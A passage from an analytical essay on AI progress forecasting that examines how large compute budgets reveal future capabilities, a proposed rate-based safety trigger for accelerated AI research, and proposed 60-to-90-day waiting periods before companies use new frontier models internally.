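| 1,000 times | 52 months | 32 months |

These figures apply to an unchanged model, and a better one may bring the same ability to users sooner. Large budgets also help with only some tasks. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, they helped far more with very hard mathematics than with software engineering. Cheaper tokens could give an existing model new abilities on the tasks that benefit from large budgets, so it is useful to know which tasks those are.

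The same approach works for memory and context length. Testers can give a model a longer context than most users can afford, or run a model too big for ordinary machines and wait for the answers. If a task requires responses within seconds, a slow model would fail it, but testers can pause a simulated version while the model works to see what it could do on faster hardware. A developer can also run its own unreleased model slowly on old servers before the new ones arrive. Outsiders usually can't do this with closed models unless the developer gives them access.

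### Safety triggers based on the rate of progress

Some safety rules respond to how fast AI is improving, whatever the cause. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common rule for deciding when AI has greatly sped up AI research. They compare a company's newest leading model with one released at least three months earlier, using a broad index such as Epoch AI's:

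rate = gain in score ÷ time between the two releases

The trigger fires if this rate is at least five times the normal rate. The normal rate comes from a fixed earlier period, so that a gradual speed-up cannot keep raising the threshold.

Mythos Preview did not trigger it. The model scored 161 on Anthropic's index, about 134 days after Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the normal 16.4. Measured from Opus 4.6, the rate was 3.29 times normal, but only two months separated Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

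The rule's response to a one-off step depends heavily on the time between the models compared. Suppose that progress is otherwise normal and a new machine adds a step on top. For the total to reach five times the normal rate, the step has to supply the other four fifths:

smallest step that fires the trigger = 4 × time between the models × normal rate

| Time between models | Smallest step, in years of normal progress |
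| --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 12 months | 4 |

A hardware jump worth a year and a half of progress could therefore set off the trigger if a company released models every three months, but not if it released them every six. Anterola and colleagues note that a company could delay a release to stay below the limit, and that outside audits might then be necessary. They would prefer to count from the date a model becomes available inside the company, but companies often don't publish that date.

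The trigger can't show whether AI research tools, extra compute or a new rack caused the improvement. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether the inputs to research changed at the same time. They also argue that unusually fast progress might justify extra safety measures whatever caused it, since defences against misuse would have less time to catch up. That seems reasonable for an immediate response, but the cause matters for what comes next. A jump from new hardware might not repeat, while AI that speeds up its own development could keep doing so.

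The rule also relies on past scores, so it cannot give advance warning of the model that triggers it. It would miss a jump in deployment alone, because a fall in price or a surge of new users does not change the best score.

### How these lead times compare with a 60 to 90 day wait

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a law to slow the use of AI to build better AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also includes testing and outside evaluators inside AI companies among its principles. Under the law, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days voluntarily, which he considers hopelessly inadequate.

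Two or three months is much shorter than the warning forecasters get from new hardware. NVIDIA announced the GB200 rack around nine months before the first customers received it, and roughly two years before companies had the racks in bulk. The wait also starts after training ends, when a capability jump has already happened, so the only consequence it can delay is the model's contribution to the next generation of AI.

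The rate-based trigger would be most useful when a jump comes from secret software, because evaluators may have had no earlier notice. It needs only scores from the new model and an older one, so evaluators with immediate access could probably apply it even within 14 days. Testing long tasks with very large budgets takes longer, and slow hardware would add to the delay.

A waiting period may have only a modest effect on the overall pace of AI progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. After a large hardware step, the previous AI model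 would be further behind, so the same wait would probably slow research more than usual.
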